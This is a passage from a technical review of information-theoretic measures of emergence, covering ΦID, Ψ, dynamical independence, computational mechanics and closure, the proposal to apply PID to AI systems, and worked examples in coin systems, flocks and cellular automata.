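Integrated information decomposition (ΦID) splits the future as well. With two parts, the present can carry information redundantly, uniquely in the first part, uniquely in the second, or synergistically, and the future can contain it in the same four ways. That makes 4 × 4 = 16 portions. Three of them are easy to picture:

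| Now → next | Two-bit example |
|---|---|
| Redundant → redundant | Both bits are copies of one bit that persists |
| Synergistic → unique | The first bit becomes the XOR of the two, and the second is tossed afresh |
| Synergistic → synergistic | Whether the bits match persists, but each bit is random |

The data determine even less of this decomposition than of PID. An investigator can calculate nine mutual informations, each between the current state of the first part, the second part or both and the next state of the first, the second or both. Determining the rest of the decomposition requires further rules about redundancy.

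### Rosas's definition of causal emergence

Rosas and colleagues consider a macro variable V that depends only on the system's present state, possibly with some random error. V is causally emergent if it has unique information about the system's next state relative to the individual parts:

Un(Vₜ; Xₜ₊₁ | Xₜ) > 0

Here Xₜ stands for all the parts, and "unique" means that no single part has the information on its own. A system therefore needs at least two parts for emergence, and V can't be emergent if one part alone determines it.

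The definition can also exclude information held by groups of parts. Emergence of order k requires information that no group of k or fewer parts has, so the requirement gets stricter as k increases. With two coins, the persistence of matching is emergence of order 1. With three coins that are otherwise random, the persistence of parity (whether the number of heads is odd or even) is emergence of order 2, because knowing any two of the coins doesn't help predict the next state.

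The central theorem of Rosas and colleagues is that a system has an emergent macro variable V of order k exactly when its parts have synergy of order k about their joint future. The amount of synergy is an upper limit on the unique information that any macro variable can have, so they call it the system's emergence capacity.

ΦID divides the capacity into two kinds. In downward causation, the whole predicts the future of a particular part, as when the XOR of two bits becomes the new value of the first. In causal decoupling, the whole predicts only a later property of the whole. With the matching coins, for example, the match persists although nobody can predict either coin. Rosas and colleagues call a variable like the match a "statistical ghost".

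*Greater than the parts* explains that the calculation can use probabilities from either interventions or passive recordings. With passive recordings, a result called "causal" generally concerns prediction, and an unrecorded influence on several parts could produce it.

### Three tests

Riedl and Rosas set out three ways to apply the theory to data.

The first estimates emergence capacity from pairs of parts. For each pair, an investigator treats the parts' present states as two sources and their joint next state as the target, and calculates the synergy. The system's score is the median over all pairs. This requires no macro variable, but it detects only synergy between two parts, so every pair in the three-coin example scores zero.

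The second applies the definition directly to a chosen V. It is the most rigorous of the three but the hardest to carry out, because it requires the joint probabilities of all the parts.

The third is Ψ, the score from the two-coin example, which needs only V and one part at a time:

Ψ = I(Vₜ; Vₜ₊₁) − Σᵢ I(Xᵢ,ₜ; Vₜ₊₁)

Ψ is positive when V carries more information about its own next value than the sum of what each part carries about that value. Some of V's information is then in no single part, so a positive Ψ is sufficient for causal emergence. Calculating Ψ does not require a redundancy function, and the computation grows only in proportion to the number of parts. For emergence of order k, the sum is over all groups of k parts instead.

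Two companion scores distinguish the kinds of emergence. Δ (delta) compares what V and the separate parts predict about one particular part:

Δ = maxⱼ [ I(Vₜ; Xⱼ,ₜ₊₁) − Σᵢ I(Xᵢ,ₜ; Xⱼ,ₜ₊₁) ]

A positive Δ is sufficient for downward causation. Γ (gamma) is the most information that V gives about the next state of any single part, maxⱼ I(Vₜ; Xⱼ,ₜ₊₁). A positive Ψ with Γ equal to zero is sufficient for causal decoupling.

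### Emergence that Ψ misses

Suppose a system consists of ten identical copies of one bit that never changes, and V is that bit. V carries 1 bit of information about its own future, and each copy also carries 1 bit about V's future, so Ψ is 1 − 10 = −9. As with the lone glider, the formula subtracts the same information many times.

A negative score is correct in this case, because a single copy determines V. But the penalty can hide emergence when the same system also contains something emergent. Suppose each part has a second bit, random except that the parity of all ten second bits persists, and V consists of the shared bit and this parity. V now carries 2 bits of information about its future. Each part still provides 1 bit about V's future, through the shared bit, and nothing about the parity. Ψ is therefore 2 − 10 = −8, although the parity contributes 1 bit of synergy. A positive Ψ is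 thus sufficient for emergence but not necessary.

### Emergence without interaction

A positive Ψ doesn't show that the parts affect one another. Suppose two coins are tossed once and left on a table, and V is whether they match. Over many repetitions, V predicts its own value a minute later with certainty, which amounts to 1 bit of information, while neither coin alone provides any information about that value. Ψ is therefore 1 bit, the highest value possible for a two-valued V, and Γ is zero, so the motionless coins meet the criteria above for causal decoupling.

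This result follows from the theory and isn't specific to Ψ. Rosas and colleagues also propose a direct measure of synergy, which is the most that any variable can predict about the next state while being independent of each part alone. They prove that any such variable counts as emergent if it predicts its own future and the system's statistics don't change over time. Matching satisfies both conditions here. However, a redundancy function that assigns no redundancy to independent coins finds 1 unique bit in each coin and no synergy. Such a function must lack one of the properties that the theory requires, so the guarantee about Ψ doesn't extend to it.

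A null model can separate the two situations by pairing one coin's record with the other coin's record from a different repetition. This keeps each coin's own behaviour but removes any connection between them. The motionless coins still score 1 bit, so none of it comes from a connection. The earlier coins, which are tossed at every step, fall from 0.531 to 0. Shuffling the records in time would work less well, because it also destroys each coin's persistence and would make the motionless pair's score look significant.

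V must also depend only on the recorded parts. A slowly changing quantity unrelated to the system, such as room temperature, predicts its own future while the parts predict nothing about it, so Ψ is positive. Rosas and colleagues warn about this case, and add that quantities calculated from several time points generally don't qualify as V either. That would exclude a moving average of a group's behaviour, which a monitor might naturally track.

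### Integrated information

Integrated information (Φ, or phi) is an earlier measure that compares a whole with its parts. Giulio Tononi, one of Hoel's co-authors in 2013, introduced it in 2004 as part of a theory of consciousness. One simple version cuts the system into pieces, adds up how much each piece predicts about its own future, and subtracts the total from how much the whole predicts about its future. Φ is the result for the cut that loses the least information. The motionless coins score 2 − 1 − 1 = 0, because each coin fully predicts its own future, while the repeatedly tossed coins score 0.531. Two copies of one persistent bit score 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, because this version counts shared information twice, as Ψ does. Other versions of Φ avoid negative values but can give conflicting results for the same system.

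### Correcting the double count

In *Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems*, Madalina Sas and colleagues add back the information that Ψ subtracts too often. If all n parts share some information about V's future, Ψ subtracts it n times when once would be right. The first correction is therefore:

corrected Ψ = Ψ + (n − 1) × Red(all n parts)

A second correction does the same for information shared by all but one of the parts, after accounting for what the first restored. The series ends after n − 1 steps, when the score equals the synergy between the parts. Each further step involves more groups of parts, so users can stop early for speed or continue for greater sensitivity.

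The first correction is enough for both examples with ten parts. It raises the value for the ten copies from −9 to 0, and the value for the system with the hidden parity from −8 to 1, which equals that system's synergy.

The price is that users have to choose a redundancy function, which Ψ avoids. Sas and colleagues use MMI. Under MMI, the fully corrected score simplifies to:

I(Vₜ; Vₜ₊₁) − maxᵢ I(Xᵢ,ₜ; Vₜ₊₁)

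The corrected score subtracts only the information from the single most informative part. Suppose the parts are ten unrelated bits that never change and V is the list of all ten. Ψ is 10 − 10 = 0, which is sensible because the list adds nothing to its entries. The corrected score is 10 − 1 = 9, because MMI treats the ten different bits as if they were the same bit.

MMI also makes the first correction sensitive to irrelevant parts, because it sets a group's redundancy equal to the contribution of its least informative member. If an eleventh part joins the ten copies but carries no information about V, the first correction becomes zero and the score stays at −9. The second correction would fix this, but two irrelevant parts would require the third correction, and so on. Large systems are likely to contain many such parts.

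Sas and colleagues tested the method on simulated birds and real fish, in groups of ten, with the group's centre as V. The simulated birds steer towards the flock's centre, align with their neighbours and avoid collisions. They circle in a rigid formation when there is no avoidance and fly almost at random when avoidance is strong. The researchers ran each setting 20 times. The fish data came from six recordings of ayu, a Japanese sweetfish, swimming in a shallow tank.

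| Group | Ψ (average) | After the first correction |
|---|---|---|
| Birds, no avoidance | −1.39 | 0.66 |
| Birds, moderate avoidance | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Birds, strong avoidance | 0.34 | almost unchanged |
| Fish | −0.01 | 0.98 |

The correction does what Sas and colleagues designed it to do, raising the scores of the rigid flock and the school of fish from negative to clearly positive. But they had expected the fish to count as emergent because the schooling is visible, and they report no comparison with a null model. That comparison matters because averages of independent movements also score above zero. If ten animals ignore one another and each one's velocity is normally distributed, with a correlation of 0.9 between successive steps, then their average velocity V gives a Ψ of 0.59 bits and a corrected score of 1.14. The almost random birds also scored above zero, even without the correction.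 A positive score for a school of fish is therefore weak evidence of schooling.

With the full series of corrections, the rigid flock scored higher than the moderately avoidant one, which Sas and colleagues did not expect. They suggest that redundancy can also drive emergence, and call for a finer exploration of the settings before drawing firm conclusions. The simplified formula suggests a plainer explanation. The centre of a rigid flock is highly predictable, and under MMI the full correction subtracts only the contribution of the best single bird.

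### More than a few parts

With three sources, information can also take mixed forms, such as a bit available either from the first source alone or from the second and third together. The number of portions grows much faster than the number of equations:

| Sources | Equations | Portions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 7 | 18 |
| 4 | 15 | 166 |
| 5 | 31 | 7,579 |
| 6 | 63 | 7,828,352 |

The number of portions in ΦID is the square of the number in the last column, so a system of just four parts has 27,556. The joint probabilities are also hard to estimate, because the amount of data needed rises steeply with the number of parts.

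Researchers can avoid computing the full decomposition by calculating only the portions that interest them, or by using a reduced decomposition whose size grows in proportion to the number of sources. They can also decompose every pair or triplet and combine the results. This is manageable for ten parts, which make 45 pairs and 120 triplets, but it misses synergy among larger groups. For example, if the parity of ten coins persists over time and the coins are otherwise random, every pair and every triplet scores zero.

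The O-information, written Ω, takes in all the parts at once and produces a single number:

Ω = (n − 2) H(X) + Σᵢ [ H(Xᵢ) − H(X₋ᵢ) ]

H(X) is the joint entropy of all n parts, and X₋ᵢ stands for all the parts except the i-th. The O-information is positive when redundancy outweighs synergy and negative when synergy outweighs redundancy. It is +1 for three copies of a fair bit and −1 for two independent fair bits and their XOR. If each of three parts holds one bit from each of these trios, the O-information is 0, the same as for three unrelated bits. Because it measures the balance between redundancy and synergy, it can be near zero even when both are large.

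### The argument for using PID in AI

In October 2026, Riedl and Rosas argued that claims of emergence in AI should rest on this framework. Researchers use "synergy" for interactions between attention heads, for the advantage of a team of agents over its members, and for the gains people make when they work with AI. Riedl and Rosas argue that nobody can compare these claims or properly dispute them without a shared criterion. They propose that a system's behaviour is emergent only if the system carries synergistic information about outcomes relevant to its task.

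Riedl and Rosas do not insist on computing a full decomposition. In one example, they use work by Riedl and Weidmann in which people answered questions alone and then with an AI system, and try to eliminate the three portions other than synergy. People improved with the AI's help even on questions it could not solve alone, so the gain can't be unique information from the AI. On questions that were also hard for the person, the two had little information to share, so the gain can't be redundancy. In a statistical model, skill at working with the AI was distinct from skill at working alone, which they take to rule out unique information from the human. They conclude that the remainder is synergy.

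The elimination is less secure than it looks, because an AI system's wrong answer may still carry information, such as a relevant fact or a reason to rule out an option. Riedl and Rosas also consider that the AI may merely remind people of things they already know. They classify this as synergy by definition, because the knowledge appears only when both are involved. On that definition, almost any improvement on such questions counts as synergy, and the criterion can't distinguish between two human-AI partnerships that most observers would regard as quite different.

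Riedl and Rosas's other examples are measurements inside language models, where synergy is concentrated in the middle layers, and experiments with groups of agents. They also offer conjectures that experiments could refute. One concerns grokking, in which a neural network memorises its training examples and much later, abruptly, begins to generalise. They predict that redundancy dominates during memorisation and synergy rises sharply at the transition, and that training methods that suppress synergy should delay generalisation without affecting memorisation.

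Riedl and Rosas respond to four alternative views. The first is that simpler quantities such as mutual information are sufficient. They reply that these mix synergy with redundancy, and that PID can help to interpret such measures without replacing them. The second view favours the O-information or integrated information. They consider these useful summaries, but argue that a precise claim still needs the distinction between synergy and redundancy. The third is that other frameworks already study interactions among many parts, for example as networks whose links join more than two nodes. Riedl and Rosas consider these frameworks complementary, because none of them classifies the kind of information that an interaction carries about a target. The fourth is that language models, teams of agents and human–AI pairs are different phenomena. They accept that the mechanisms differ and leave it to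 experiments on their conjectures to show whether the common description is more than an analogy.

The case for PID is strong as a shared vocabulary but weaker as a falsifiable criterion. It describes a real difference between the XOR gate and the pair of copies that ordinary mutual information doesn't capture. But a falsifiable criterion needs a definite answer to whether synergy is above zero, and for two unrelated bits that persist, the answer depends on the redundancy function. Riedl and Rosas say that many of these functions agree in practice. The two in their multi-agent example are MMI and Williams and Beer's original measure, and Liardi and colleagues point out that both have the fault of comparing amounts of information without regard to content, so their agreement cannot rule out a shared error. A more informative check would compare one of them with a function that assigns no redundancy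 to independent sources.

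## Theory: large-scale processes that predict themselves

The third family of measures compares a macro variable with all the parts together, rather than one at a time as Ψ does, so it needs no redundancy function. An investigator predicts the macro variable's next value twice, once from its own past and once from the past of the whole system. If the whole system's past doesn't improve the prediction, the macro variable is closed, and anyone forecasting it can ignore the parts.

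Barnett and Seth illustrate this with a galaxy. We can use Newton's laws to calculate how the average position and total momentum of its stars will change without knowing the position of any particular star. Most other summaries of the stars lack this property. For example, the distance between two stars also depends on the pull of all the others.

### Dynamical independence

Barnett and Seth measure the difference between the two predictions with transfer entropy, a standard measure of information flow. For a microstate X and a macro variable Y, it is:

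T(X→Y) = H(Yₜ | past of Y) − H(Yₜ | past of Y and X)

The first term is the uncertainty that remains for someone who has recorded only the macro variable, and the second is the uncertainty that remains for someone who has recorded all the parts. T is the dynamical dependence of Y on X, so a lower value indicates a more self-contained macro variable. If T is zero, Y is dynamically independent of X.

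The two coins from the earlier example, whose matching tends to persist, show how this works for three different macro variables:

| Macro variable | Uncertainty given its own past | Uncertainty given both coins' past | Dynamical dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the coins match | 0.469 bits | 0.469 bits | 0 |
| What the first coin shows | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| Whether both coins show heads | 0.72 bits | 0.64 bits | 0.08 bits |

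"Both heads" is not closed because "not both heads" includes cases with different chances of leading to two heads. The probability is 0.45 after two tails and 0.05 after one head and one tail. Someone who knows only that the last toss wasn't two heads can't tell which probability applies.

The first coin is trivially closed, because nothing in the past predicts it. Barnett and Seth accept that a dynamically independent process need not predict itself at all.

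Unlike Ψ, transfer entropy doesn't change when someone relabels the parts. Closed variables can also nest. If Y is independent of X, and a coarser summary of Y is independent of Y, then that summary is independent of X. When a system has an environment, Barnett and Seth include the environment's past in both predictions, so that outside influences don't make the macro variable look less closed.

*Multivariate Granger Causality and Generalized Variance* (2010) had already proposed searching for macro variables that are as independent as possible of their parts. It also described an alternative called G-emergence, in which a macro variable must be autonomous from its parts and causally dependent on them. Dynamical independence drops the second requirement and requires that the parts add nothing to the prediction of the macro variable's future.

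### Searching for macro variables in linear systems

A linear model predicts each variable as a weighted sum of past values plus noise. Suppose two variables, x and y, follow these rules, with independent noise of variance 1 in each:

next x = 0.5x + 0.3y + noise

next y = 0.3x + 0.5y + noise

Adding the two lines gives the next value of x + y as 0.8(x + y) plus noise, so the sum is closed. The difference x − y is also closed, since its next value is 0.2(x − y) plus noise. The variable x is not closed, because the best forecast from its own past has an error variance of 1.12, compared with 1 for a forecast that also uses y.

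In linear systems, Barnett and Seth take the logarithm of the ratio of these two error variances, which gives about 0.11 for x and zero for the sum. This quantity, called Granger causality, is equivalent to transfer entropy when the noise is normally distributed.

With more variables, the right sums are harder to spot. Barnett and Seth consider macro variables made of m weighted sums of the n parts. Two sets of sums count as the same macro variable if each can be calculated from the other, as with a sum and twice that sum. The search therefore covers all m-dimensional subspaces of an n-dimensional space. Specifying one takes m(n − m) numbers, which is 51 for a three-dimensional macro variable in a 20-channel recording.

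Barnett and Seth found no formula for the best subspace, so a program has to search for it by repeatedly adjusting the weights to reduce the dependence. Different starting points can lead to different local minima, which Barnett and Seth keep as useful results. They combine the least dependent variables at every size into what they call an emergence portrait of the system.

Whether perfectly independent variables exist depends heavily on how many past time steps the model uses. If it uses only one, the conditions for independence give as many equations as there are unknown weights, so solutions should exist at every size, although some may not be real numbers. If it uses two or more, there are more equations than unknowns and usually no exact solution. A one-step model fitted to a brain recording is therefore likely to have perfectly independent variables almost regardless of what the recording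 contains.

Barnett and Seth infer independence when a test fails to detect dependence, but the test is more likely to miss a real dependence when the recording is short or noisy. A claim of independence is convincing only if the test could have detected a modest dependence in the same amount of data.

### Trivial solutions

A constant and the full microstate are closed macro variables in every system. A constant leaves nothing to predict. The microstate's own past is the past of the whole system, so predicting from one is the same as predicting from the other. Barnett and Seth exclude both variables by requiring 0 < m < n. The corresponding rule for discrete states is that the macro variable must take at least two values and merge at least two microstates.

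Several trivial cases still satisfy this rule. Pure noise is closed, as the first coin shows. So is any part that the other parts don't affect, including every part in a collection of unconnected parts. Conserved quantities, such as the galaxy's total momentum, are closed because they never change. Closure alone is therefore no more evidence of organisation than a positive Ψ is.

### Causal states and statistical complexity

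Computational mechanics, which James Crutchfield and colleagues developed, separates noise from structure by measuring how much a process must remember. Two past sequences belong to the same causal state if they give the same probabilities for every possible future. The causal states, together with the probabilities of moving between them, form the process's ε-machine (epsilon-machine), the simplest model that predicts as well as the entire past does. Statistical complexity is the entropy of the causal states:

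C = −Σ p(s) log₂ p(s)

The golden mean process is a common example. It produces a sequence of 0s and 1s in which two 0s never occur in a row. After a 1, a fair coin toss decides the next symbol, and after a 0, the next symbol is always 1. (The number of allowed sequences grows as 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on, with a ratio that approaches the golden mean.)

Only the last symbol matters for the future, so there are two causal states, "last symbol 1" and "last symbol 0". The process enters the second state only from the first, and does so half the time. The second state is therefore half as common as the first, which gives probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3. The statistical complexity is:

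C = (2/3) log₂(3/2) + (1/3) log₂ 3 = 0.918 bits

Most of this memory does not reduce uncertainty about the future. Without the past, the next symbol has an entropy of 0.918 bits. Knowing the past, the uncertainty is 1 bit two-thirds of the time and zero otherwise, an average of 0.667 bits. The past thus provides only 0.252 bits of information about the future.

A sequence of fair coin tosses has one causal state and a statistical complexity of zero, because past tosses don't change the odds of future ones. A sequence of identical symbols also scores zero. The strictly alternating sequence 0101… scores 1 bit, since an observer must remember the last symbol to predict the next. Statistical complexity is therefore zero for both complete randomness and uniformity, whereas entropy is highest for randomness.

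A simple system can have a macro variable with a complicated ε-machine. The two coins have just two causal states, "matching" and "differing". One macro variable records only whether both coins show heads. Right after two heads, the chance of two heads on the next toss is 0.45. Each further toss that isn't two heads makes it less likely that the coins match, so this chance gradually falls towards 0.09. Each number of tosses since the last two heads gives a different prediction and is therefore a separate causal state, so this macro variable has infinitely many causal states.

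### Three kinds of closure

Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *Software in the natural world*, combine dynamical independence with computational mechanics. They compare a closed macro variable to software. When a program runs the command c = a + b, the value of c depends on a and b but not on the state of any particular electron in the computer. Their theory defines three ways in which a macro variable can be self-contained:

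- Informational closure means that the macro variable's past predicts its future as well as the full system's past does, however far ahead one looks. This is the idea behind dynamical independence.
- Causal closure concerns two machines. The macro variable's ε-machine groups its own past sequences by what they predict about its future. A second machine, the υ-machine (upsilon-machine), groups the past sequences of the whole system by what they predict about the same future. The macro variable is causally closed if the two machines have equivalent states.
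- Computational closure means that the macro variable's ε-machine can be obtained by merging causal states of the full system's ε-machine.

Rosas and colleagues prove that informational and causal closure always occur together. The machine at each level is the coarsest summary that keeps all the predictive information available at that level, so if the macro level has as much predictive information as the micro level, the two summaries must make the same distinctions.

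They also prove that informational closure implies computational closure when the macro variable depends only on the present microstate, but the reverse is false. In one example, states 1 and 3 lead at random to 1 or 2, while states 2 and 4 lead at random to 3 or 4. Let the macro variable be A for states 1 and 2 and B for states 3 and 4. If the starting state is random, the sequence of As and Bs looks like fair coin tosses. Its ε-machine has a single state, which can be obtained from any other machine by merging all of that machine's states, so the macro variable is computationally closed. But anyone who sees the microstate can predict the next letter with certainty, so the macro variable isn't informationally closed.

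In a system whose next state depends only on its present one, a macro variable is closed if all the microstates within each macrostate have the same probability of moving to any given macrostate. The earlier three-state chain fails this test when A and B are grouped, and Hoel uses random walkers to check for much the same problem.

A macro variable can fail this test and still be closed if its own history makes up for the missing detail. Suppose a system cycles through a → b → c → d and back to a, and the macro variable distinguishes only {a, b} from {c, d}. From a, the system stays in the same group at the next step, but from b it moves to the other, so the test fails. However, the last two values of the macro variable always identify the exact state.

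The Ehrenfest model of a gas passes the test. It has n molecules in two connected chambers. At each step, a randomly chosen molecule moves to the other chamber with probability q. If the first chamber contains z molecules, its count falls by one with probability qz/n and rises by one with probability q(n − z)/n. With 40 molecules, 30 of them in the first chamber, and q = 0.5, these probabilities are 0.375 and 0.125, regardless of which 30 molecules are in the first chamber.

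The number of molecules in the first chamber is therefore closed. An observer can simulate it with 41 states instead of the full system's roughly one trillion (2⁴⁰). Choosing where to place individual molecules gives no extra control over the count, so the ambiguity in the cholesterol example does not arise here.

But closure doesn't single out the count as the right level of description, because the position of a single molecule is closed too. Each molecule changes chambers with probability q/n at every step, regardless of where the others are. The Ehrenfest molecules exert no forces on one another, but Rosas and colleagues also apply the theory to interacting systems, including a Hopfield network, a simple model of memory in which each neuron is on or off. The network's connections are set from stored patterns so that each neuron's input depends only on how closely the current activity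 resembles each pattern. These similarities are closed, so a network with five stored patterns can be described by five numbers, however many neurons it has.

A system can have several closed levels. One example is a random walker on a network with two communities of 10 nodes and three of 20, where links are stronger within communities than between them. The walker's position can be described by its exact node (80 possible values), its community (five) or the size of that community (two). Rosas and colleagues show that the community and its size are both closed levels.

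They organise such levels by comparing their ε-machines, which also deals with some of the trivial cases. Noise has the same one-state machine as a constant, so neither counts as computing anything. Two macro variables that are copies of each other have the same machine and count as one computation. But a single molecule in the Ehrenfest model still counts as non-trivial, because its present position helps predict its next one.

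In all these examples, the closed variable follows from known equations. When working from data instead, an investigator must estimate the ε-machines, which Rosas and colleagues identify as the main obstacle to studying large systems. If the recording leaves out part of the system, causal closure, like Rosas's causal emergence, concerns only prediction.

### One system under all three families

A system of three bits is small enough that every score can be calculated exactly. At each step, its next state is equally likely to be any of the four states with the same parity as the present one. From 000, for instance, it moves to 000, 011, 101 or 110, each with probability 1/4. The macro variable is parity, which never changes.

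In Hoel's 2013 theory, describing the system by its parity does not increase EI. The eight states have an EI of 1 bit, which is 3 bits minus 2 bits of uncertainty about the successor. Parity also has an EI of 1 bit, with no uncertainty to subtract. Hoel's later score, CP, divides EI by the size of the description, so it rises from 1/3 for the eight states to 1 for parity.

If all eight starting states are equally likely, present parity provides 1 bit of information about future parity and none of the three bits alone provides any, so Ψ is 1 bit. Parity is also closed, because all three bits together predict future parity no better than present parity does.

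The full system's ε-machine has only two causal states, "even" and "odd", each with probability 1/2, so its statistical complexity is 1 bit. Parity has the same ε-machine. In Rosas and colleagues' terms, the two levels are computationally equivalent, so parity performs all of the system's computation and the individual bits add only noise.

The scores disagree because each compares parity with something different. EI compares the amount of information that gets through at the two scales, and CP compares that amount with the most that each description could convey. Ψ compares the whole with single parts, while closure compares it with the complete microstate. Small changes to the system or the description separate these comparisons:

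| System and macro variable | Change in EI | Change in CP | Ψ | Closed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three bits redrawn with the same parity; parity | 0 | +0.67 | 1 bit | Yes |
| The same system with parity as one of its bits; parity | 0 | +0.67 | 0 | Yes |
| Three bits that never change; parity | −2 bits | 0 | 1 bit | Yes |
| Two coins; whether both show heads | −0.47 bits | −0.20 | 0.05 bits | No |

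The second row shows the same system with different labels. The first bit is now the parity, and the other two are unchanged. As with the relabelled coins, Ψ falls to zero, while EI and CP stay the same.

Freezing the bits removes the noise and makes the eight states perfectly predictable, so CP is already 1 before grouping and cannot rise. Grouping lowers EI from 3 bits to 1 because parity leaves out two bits that also persist. Ψ and closure stay the same because a single bit still carries no information about parity and the complete microstate still adds nothing to the prediction.

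"Both heads" has a positive Ψ without being closed. It provides slightly more information about its own future than the separate coins do, but less than the two coins provide together. The relabelled system shows the reverse, closure without a positive Ψ, so neither property implies the other.

Ψ also depends on the distribution of states. Any single recording of the three-bit system contains only one parity, so the observed parity has no entropy and Ψ is zero. The value of 1 bit requires many recordings with random starting states.

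### Common frameworks

Two works from late 2026 try to bring such theories together. In *The Logic of Emergence*, Wolpert and Krakauer (2026) start from the observation that scientists need different mathematical languages to describe the world at different scales. They use model theory, the branch of logic that studies how formal theories relate to the structures they describe. They aim to unify earlier work based on coarse-graining, broken symmetry, dimension reduction, several accounts of causality, and renormalisation, a method in physics for deriving large-scale laws from small-scale ones.

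Wolpert and Krakauer study relations between whole fields, such as chemistry and genetics or neurobiology and psychology. They find that the same fields can be ordered in several ways. Under another relation, which allows cycles, all the fields could collapse into one. This kind of unification is about what it means for one theory to emerge from another, a more general question than whether parity scores higher than three bits.

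*Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) stays closer to the measures. It uses category theory, which describes objects through the relations between them. It treats a description of a system as a category and a coarse-graining as a functor, a mapping that preserves how those relations combine. A coarse-graining shows emergence if it belongs to a class that the investigator allows, does more than rename things, and improves a chosen attribute of the description.

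Liu and Zhang fit three dynamical theories into this scheme: Hoel's, computational mechanics, and a measure based on how nearly reversible a system's dynamics are. They do not include Ψ or dynamical independence. For Hoel's theory, the attribute is EI. For computational mechanics, they suggest predictive efficiency, which is the information a description carries about the future divided by the description's entropy.

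In the golden mean process, merging memories raises predictive efficiency. An observer who remembers the last two symbols has three equally likely memories (11, 01 and 10), which take 1.585 bits to store and provide 0.252 bits of information about the future, an efficiency of 0.16. Merging 11 with 01 gives the two causal states, which provide the same information from 0.918 bits of memory, an efficiency of 0.27. In the three-bit system, replacing the microstate with parity raises the efficiency from 1/3 to 1, the same values as for CP.

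Closure has a smaller role in this framework than in the third family. Liu and Zhang treat it as a condition for a macro model to be acceptable or accurate, not as evidence of emergence. They point out that merging every state into one satisfies consistency requirements without improving anything. Under their definition, the three-bit system is not emergent if the attribute is EI, but it can be if the attribute is predictive efficiency. They leave the choice of attribute to each scientific community.

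## Exact tests in cellular automata and other small simulated systems

Measures of emergence are easiest to check on systems whose larger objects everyone already recognises, such as cellular automata. Researchers know the entire rule, can start the grid in any state, and agree that a glider is a unit of some kind, whatever they think of its philosophical status. None of this is true of a brain. Detecting gliders is only a minimum test, but a measure that fails it deserves little trust on recordings of neurons.

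The Game of Life is a cellular automaton. An elementary cellular automaton is simpler still, with a single row of cells in which each cell's next state depends only on its own current state and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible patterns, and a rule assigns "alive" or "dead" to each pattern, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules. Gershenson and Fernández (2012), in *Complexity and Information*, count only 88 classes of rules that differ in substance.

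Some of these rules soon freeze or fall into a cycle, others look random, and a few produce long-lived moving structures. Rule 110 belongs to the last group. A cell is dead at the next step if all three cells are alive, if all three are dead, or if only the left one is alive. Otherwise it is alive. From a random start, the row settles into a background pattern that repeats every 14 cells, and moving structures called gliders travel across it and collide.

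### Gliders and excess information

Hoel's effective information averages over every state that a system could be in. Balduzzi (2011), in *Detecting emergent processes in cellular automata with excess information*, used a relative of it that applies to one outcome at a time and depends on how many causes could have produced that outcome. For a rule without randomness:

ei = log₂ (possible inputs / inputs that lead to this outcome)

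The next state of a cell in the Game of Life depends on a 3-by-3 block, which has 512 possible patterns. Of these, 140 make the middle cell alive and 372 make it dead. A live cell therefore carries log₂(512/140) = 1.87 bits of information about the previous step, and a dead cell carries 0.46 bits.

Excess information is the effective information (ei) of a group of cells minus the total ei of its two parts, when the group is split where the connection between them is weakest. Balduzzi found that it was negative for a blank patch of grid, where the cells' information is redundant, and positive for a glider. It was zero when he treated two patches as a single unit even though they were too far apart to affect each other.

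He also tested whether ei could trace a glider's path. With a glider in one 3-by-3 square, he looked for the square whose state twenty steps earlier carried the most information about it. ei peaked exactly where the glider had been, five cells back along the diagonal. Most measures of dependence would pass this test, since a glider arriving on an otherwise blank grid must have come from that square.

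Another of Balduzzi's results is harder to dismiss. He took two 3-by-3 squares, separated by a distance and a time that matched a glider's speed, and grouped together all patterns in the first square that had the same effect on the second. There were many groups at short distances, but their number fell exponentially as the distance grew and then levelled off at five. Four of these were the phases of the glider, and the fifth held every pattern that never reached the second square. The program was not given the number of phases, although Balduzzi had chosen the size of the squares and the speed with gliders in mind.

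His other test system was a pair of Hopfield networks, each with eight cells. Such a network tends to settle into one of several stored patterns, called attractors. Network A influenced network B, but B did not influence A. B began in one attractor. A settled into a different one and then pushed B into it. While B was at rest, its own previous state carried more information about its next state than A's did (2.42 bits against 0.31). At the height of the push, A's state carried 6.89 bits about B's next state, and B's carried 1.96.

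Excess information for the networks was negative throughout. The groups of cells with the highest excess information were usually pairs with weak scores, but during the push Balduzzi found groups of five. He concluded that the transitions between attractors are emergent but the attractors are not, although no single cell is responsible for an attractor. The theory of closure gives a different result, because a Hopfield network's similarity to its stored patterns is a self-contained macro variable whether or not the network is in transition. Balduzzi called his definition of emergence provisional, since he had examined a small fraction of the possible groupings in only two kinds of automaton.

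### Particle collisions and flocks

Rosas and colleagues (2020) simulated collisions between objects in the Game of Life. On a 15-by-15 grid, they placed two objects facing each other, each a glider, a lightweight spaceship (a larger moving pattern) or nothing. They varied the positions at random, ran the rule for 1,000 steps and repeated this 50,000 times. Their macro variable V recorded which types of object, if any, were on the board (still lifes, oscillators, gliders or spaceships). A program identified the objects by matching known shapes, and failed to recognise at least one in 2% of runs.

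The types present at the start gave 0.99 bits of information about the types present at the end. The information each of the 225 cells gave separately about the final types added up to about 0.41 bits. The difference is Ψ = 0.58 bits, which meets the criterion for Rosas's causal emergence. The starting types also gave almost no information about the final state of any single cell (at most 0.009 bits), so Rosas and colleagues suggest that the particles may be causally decoupled from the cells.

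This result depends on the set of possible starting boards, which can change the sign of Ψ even when particles never interact. In a simpler case, a board holds one particle, and V is again its type. If the particle is equally likely to be a glider or a lightweight spaceship, V provides 1 bit about its own future and the cells provide a total of 0.74 bits, so Ψ is 0.26. If a blank board is a third equally likely option, V provides 1.58 bits, but the cells provide a total of 3.56 because a live cell anywhere now rules out the blank board, and Ψ falls to about −2.

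The choice of V matters even more. When V consisted of a lone glider's position, heading and phase, Ψ was −23. Rosas and colleagues obtained a positive score with a V that leaves out position, the information that single cells reveal best. Their experiment shows that Ψ can confirm a level of description that people who study the Game of Life already use, but not that Ψ could have been used to find that description, because Rosas and colleagues supplied the list of types, the shapes to match and the mix of starting boards.

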